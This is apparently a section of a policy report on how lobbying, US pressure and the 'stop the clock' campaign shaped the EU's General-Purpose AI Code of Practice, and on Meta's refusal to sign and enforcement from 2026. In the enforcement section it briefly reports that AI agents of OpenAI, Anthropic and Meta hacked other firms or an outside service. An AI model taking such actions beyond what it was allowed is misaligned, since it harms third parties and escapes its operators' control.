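The evidence that lobbying changed the discrimination item is circumstantial. The companies objected to the item in the second draft, and the chairs changed it in the next one. The identical wording suggests that Google and Microsoft coordinated or copied from a common source, but it doesn't show what persuaded the chairs. The risk list was also unsettled before the companies wrote their papers. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office said the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines instead, and the chairs warned that they expected to make significant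 changes.

Legal limits explain some of the movement. The Code could only spell out duties in the Act, and the chairs later wrote that their work involved "challenging legal constraints". They would have had good reason to remove a measure with no basis in the Act even if no company had objected. But the law did not require everything in the third draft. The chairs made considering discrimination mandatory again between March and July 2025, although the Act's definition of systemic risk had not changed. They evidently had some discretion, and lobbying could affect how they used it.

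The political climate also favoured the companies. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, a week after the criticism from Meta and Google, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The third draft came out a month later. The chairs had reason to heed her, because she was responsible for the AI Office, which would judge whether the finished Code was adequate. But the Commission was already trying to simplify EU rules in general, so her promise may have been a response to the companies, a result of that wider policy, or both. Neither the drafts nor the published extracts from the lobby papers show that the Commission told the chairs what to change.

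### Pressure from the other side

Those who wanted a stricter code objected strongly to the third draft. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen of their "great concern" about its treatment of fundamental rights. CAIDP told the AI Office that the draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act" and would require providers to disclose little more than contact details. A broad coalition of rightsholders warned that the draft could undermine existing legal protections, according to STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025). STM, which belonged to the coalition, adds that Spain and other governments called for a comprehensive revision, but does not say what they wanted changed.

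Several of the measures that these groups had criticised were stronger in the final Code. The order of events is as much evidence that companies' opponents strengthened the final Code as that companies weakened the third draft. Nemitz and Oueslati warned in June 2025 that US companies were weakening the Code in its last stage, but the final text only partly supports this. The check on third-party datasets disappeared during those months, while the provisions on pirate sites, infringing output and discrimination became stricter.

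Marcelin and Apraxine report that civil society groups, including rightsholders, acknowledged improvements in the finished Code but remained dissatisfied, while the co-chairs of the European Parliament's working group on the AI Act welcomed its completion. The chairs responsible for the safety chapter called it the best framework of its kind in the world.

They also shared industry's worry about the Act's computing threshold. They had written the chapter for 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission adjusted it. Some representatives of large technology companies welcomed the changes, while others still maintained that the Code went beyond the Act.

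## What came of the calls to “stop the clock” and of Meta's refusal to sign?

Besides arguing over the Code's wording, companies and governments asked the EU to postpone the AI Act itself, and Meta refused to sign the finished Code. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover uses such as education and migration. It kept the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, and these apply to Meta and every other provider.

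### The first calls for a pause

In April 2025, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission to oppose the Code as drafted. It also sent the letter to several European governments, according to Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025). One person familiar with the letter told Bloomberg that the Mission wanted the AI Act's entire phased introduction paused unless the EU addressed American concerns.

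Bertuzzi (2025), who had seen a detailed commentary from the US side, described much the same request in *How the US government wants to rewrite EU’s code of practice*. If the EU would not pause the Act, the US wanted it at least to make the Code more flexible and less prescriptive, keep it closer to the Act and protect trade secrets better. Companies had already asked for most of this. Haeck (2025), in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*, reported that the Mission also repeated the companies' main complaint, writing that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act".

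The US government could put pressure on the EU in ways that companies could not. The law firm DLA Piper expected the dispute over AI rules to come up in any negotiations between the US and the EU, and thought it could lead to higher US tariffs on European goods.

Some EU governments also wanted a delay. Pinsent Masons (2025) reported that Poland had drafted proposals that included a possible "stop the clock" law. Such a law changes only the dates on which rules begin to apply, not the rules themselves. The EU had already done this with companies' duties on sustainability reporting and due diligence. In June the Commission said it was open to a pause if the tools companies needed to comply were not ready in time, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

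### The open letter of 3 July

The best-known demand came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst. In an open letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three of her colleagues, the signatories asked for a two-year pause, or "clock-stop", before the AI Act's main duties took effect. They wanted it to cover both the high-risk rules due in August 2026 and the duties for general-purpose models due in August 2025.

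They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and pointed out that guidelines and standards were still in development. They argued that two more years would give companies time to implement the rules and the EU time to simplify them. Their only specific point about general-purpose models was that the duties were about to begin and the Commission had still not released the Code. They did not criticise anything in the drafts.

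Press reports differ on how many people signed. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025) put the number at 44 chief executives, citing the Financial Times, while DIGIT counted 49 business leaders. The copy on the Initiative's website has 58 names. Five signed for trade associations and one for the Initiative, which leaves 52 companies. Some of them probably joined after the first reports.

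The signatories include Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and TotalEnergies, as well as many start-ups, the games publisher Ravensburger and the sugar producer Südzucker. None of the large US technology firms signed. Few of the signatories develop general-purpose models, though France's Mistral and Germany's Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, do. Most of the others were probably more worried about the high-risk rules.

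The letter came 30 days before the duties for general-purpose models began. Only the European Parliament and the member states could change that date, on a proposal from the Commission, and they could hardly have passed even a very short law in that time. Companies could realistically hope only for leniency on these duties.

### What the Commission refused and what the EU later granted

The Commission rejected the demand the next day. "There is no stop the clock," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists, and he also ruled out a grace period, according to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He said the Commission could do very little about the deadlines because they were in a law that the Parliament and the member states had adopted.

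Regnier was more accommodating on everything outside the legal text. He said the Commission could discuss when signatories would have to start following the Code, and mentioned the end of the year. He also pointed to a package of simplification measures planned for later in 2025. A journalist asked about an interview in which Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had reportedly said the Commission would decide the following month whether to stop the clock. Regnier did not contradict her.

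In September, Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told a committee of the European Parliament that there would be no "overall moratorium", as Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) reported. That still allowed for a partial one. Two months later the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027, depending on when technical standards and the bodies that check compliance were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

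The proposal became the AI Omnibus, which the EU adopted in July 2026. It moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission. The companies had asked for a two-year delay to the rules due in August 2026 and got sixteen months. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the people shown.

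The dates for the general-purpose model duties did not change. The duties had been in force for almost a year when the Omnibus became law, and the AI Office got its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 as planned.

In June 2025 the Commission tied any pause to missing compliance tools, which may explain why the two sets of rules fared so differently. The main tool for high-risk systems was a set of technical standards, which were running late. For general-purpose models it was the Code, which the Commission published a week after the open letter, so the letter's one specific argument for delaying those duties no longer applied. The late standards explain the high-risk delay at least as well as the letter does, although pressure from companies and governments may have influenced the length of the delay.

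### Refusal as a bargaining tool

Companies could also apply pressure without seeking to change the law. Haeck pointed out in May 2025 that the Code's success depended on whether developers such as Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed it. The Commission therefore needed a text they would accept, and any of them could gain by sounding reluctant.

The threat not to sign had limited force, because a company that stayed out would still have to obey the AI Act and would find it harder to show that it did. Regnier told companies that signatories would "benefit from increased trust". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, wanted the obligations behind the Code to apply "somehow" to companies that did not sign.

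A threat not to sign also had the most influence while the chairs were still writing the Code. After publication on 10 July, a refusal could damage the Code only if enough other companies also refused.

### Meta's reasons

In February 2025, Meta's Joel Kaplan called the draft Code "unworkable and infeasible" but did not commit the company to signing or refusing. On 18 July, eight days after the final text came out, he wrote on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), his reasons were that the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

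The first ground is a weak reason for staying out. Signatories face some uncertainty because signing the Code does not guarantee compliance, but Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) noted that companies that stay out give up the legal certainty that signing offers. Kaplan might have meant that signing would expose Meta to disputes about what the Code's vaguer terms require, but the published quotations do not name any measure.

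Meta's second ground, that the Code goes "far beyond" the Act, is stronger. The final Code requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models in most cases, whereas the Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing. But "far beyond" is harder to defend for the Code as a whole, because the chairs had by then dropped the performance indicators and the checks on third-party datasets. Meta could also have signed the Code without the chapter it objected to. It rejected all three chapters, which suggests a broader objection to EU policy and fits Kaplan's opening line that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI".

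LatestLY reported that Kaplan also cited the open letter, saying that "over 40 of Europe's largest businesses" had called for a delay. The number is right, but the description is loose, since many signatories were start-ups. Some of Europe's largest companies, including Siemens, SAP and Bosch, did not sign, although Siemens's former subsidiary Siemens Energy did.

Kaplan's use of the letter is a bigger problem. He said that Meta shared the businesses' concerns about "this over-reach", according to a Reuters extract on the website of the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. But the businesses had complained about complexity and missing guidance, and they wrote a week before the Code was published, so they could not have been objecting to the final text.

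### Who signed

On 1 August 2025, the Commission announced 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic signed as well. Several of these companies had criticised the Code much as Meta had:

- **Google** had objected to the drafts as going beyond the Act, and signed with reservations.
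- **Microsoft** had made the same objection. On the day Meta refused, its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft would probably sign and praised the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry.
- **Mistral and Black Forest Labs** had both signed the open letter asking for a two-year delay. They then signed the Code within weeks or months of it.
- **xAI** signed only the Safety and Security chapter, saying that it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It thereby accepted the chapter with the outside evaluations and stayed out of the one on copyright.

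These decisions left Meta with little leverage. Mistral's signature especially weakens Kaplan's argument, because Mistral was the most prominent model developer behind the letter he cited. A company could ask for more time and still sign the Code. If the duties were going to start on schedule, a company worried about uncertainty had good reason to accept the Commission's offer.

Apple, Hugging Face and the leading Chinese developers are also absent from the list of signatories, although Apple and Hugging Face were reportedly invited to the provider workshops. But Meta made its refusal public and presented it as a criticism of EU policy.

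The list of signatories on the European Commission's page on the Code has since shrunk from 28 names plus xAI in an earlier version to 21 plus xAI in a later one. Eight little-known organisations, including Accexible, Lawise and Cyber Institute, are no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta has joined. No large developer has left. The Commission has not explained the change on the page. Some of the eight may have withdrawn or turned out not to be developing general-purpose models.

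Meta gave up some influence by refusing to sign. According to the European Commission, signatories now have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. Questions that the final text left open may come up there, and Meta, which rejected the Code over its legal uncertainties, could have argued for clearer answers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office had to rely on cooperation. In March 2026, one of its officials said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but that larger ones hesitated to share information, even through the mandatory summary of training data. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, does not name the companies, but the complaint was evidently not just about Meta, since most large providers had signed the Code.

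On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order companies to reduce risks. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine.

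The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

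More than 30 companies received requests, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta was among them or whether non-signatories faced more questions, as the Commission had warned they might.

Signing has not protected companies from scrutiny. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, after their AI agents hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) put it more mildly, reporting that the Commission was questioning the two companies about safety incidents. As of early December 2026, no fine under the rules for general-purpose models appears to be public.

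The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* describes a similar incident at Meta, whose model Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an outside service during testing. The reports about the AI Office's inquiries do not mention Meta. The Office may have questioned Meta privately or decided that the cases differed. So far there is no public sign that Meta has been treated more harshly for refusing to sign the Code.

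### How Meta complies

Meta would have to give most of its evidence of compliance to the AI Office privately, including its technical documentation and any comparison of its own measures with the Code's. The public can check only the summary of training data that every provider must publish.

Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Muse Spark, which the company placed on the EU market on 8 April 2026. Because the model is new, the AI Office can already enforce the rules against it. Meta follows the Commission's template and answers "No" to the question of whether it has signed the Code.

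Many of the other answers are very general. Meta reports more than 10 trillion tokens (small units of data) each for text, for images and video, and for audio, and describes the sources of all three in the same way. In the template's section for large public datasets, Meta names none and refers to a mix of public and licensed data and material from its own services, including public posts on Facebook and Instagram. It confirms that it also trained on people's interactions with the model.

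The answer on copyright is the most relevant to the dispute over the Code. Asked how it respects the opt-outs of authors and publishers, Meta links to a page about its web crawlers. Elsewhere it says only that the crawlers "are designed to respect standard web protocols". Signing the Code would have committed Meta to following robots.txt and other appropriate opt-out signals. Meta may follow these signals anyway, but rightsholders cannot tell from this summary.

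The AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, partly because Meta had moved key information to other web pages. The grades come from the lab's own scoring method and have no legal force. The lab's notes mistakenly name a different model, MAI Image 2, at one point, but the main criticism holds up when checked against Meta's document. The AI Office is responsible for deciding whether the summary is "sufficiently detailed", as Article 53 requires.

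Meta's duties also depend on whether it publishes its models' weights. Despite Kaplan's complaints on behalf of open-source models, Meta did not release the weights of the first Muse Spark, so the Act's open-source exemption could not apply to that model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that the company returned to open models on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence. This licence allows commercial use, so Glimmer could qualify for the exemption from the documentation duties if Meta also publishes the required information about its architecture and use.

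Opening the weights would change less for the most capable models, because the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Next Web reported that Meta planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and had not decided about version 1.3, its strongest model at the time. If either falls into the systemic-risk class, Meta must meet the full set of duties whatever licence it chooses.

Although Meta refused to sign the general-purpose AI code, it signed the separate Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, which covers marking and labelling AI output. The European Commission (2026) still listed it as a signatory on 18 November. In July 2026, Meta promised to work with the AI Office to keep compliance in this area "practical, interoperable and genuinely useful", according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).
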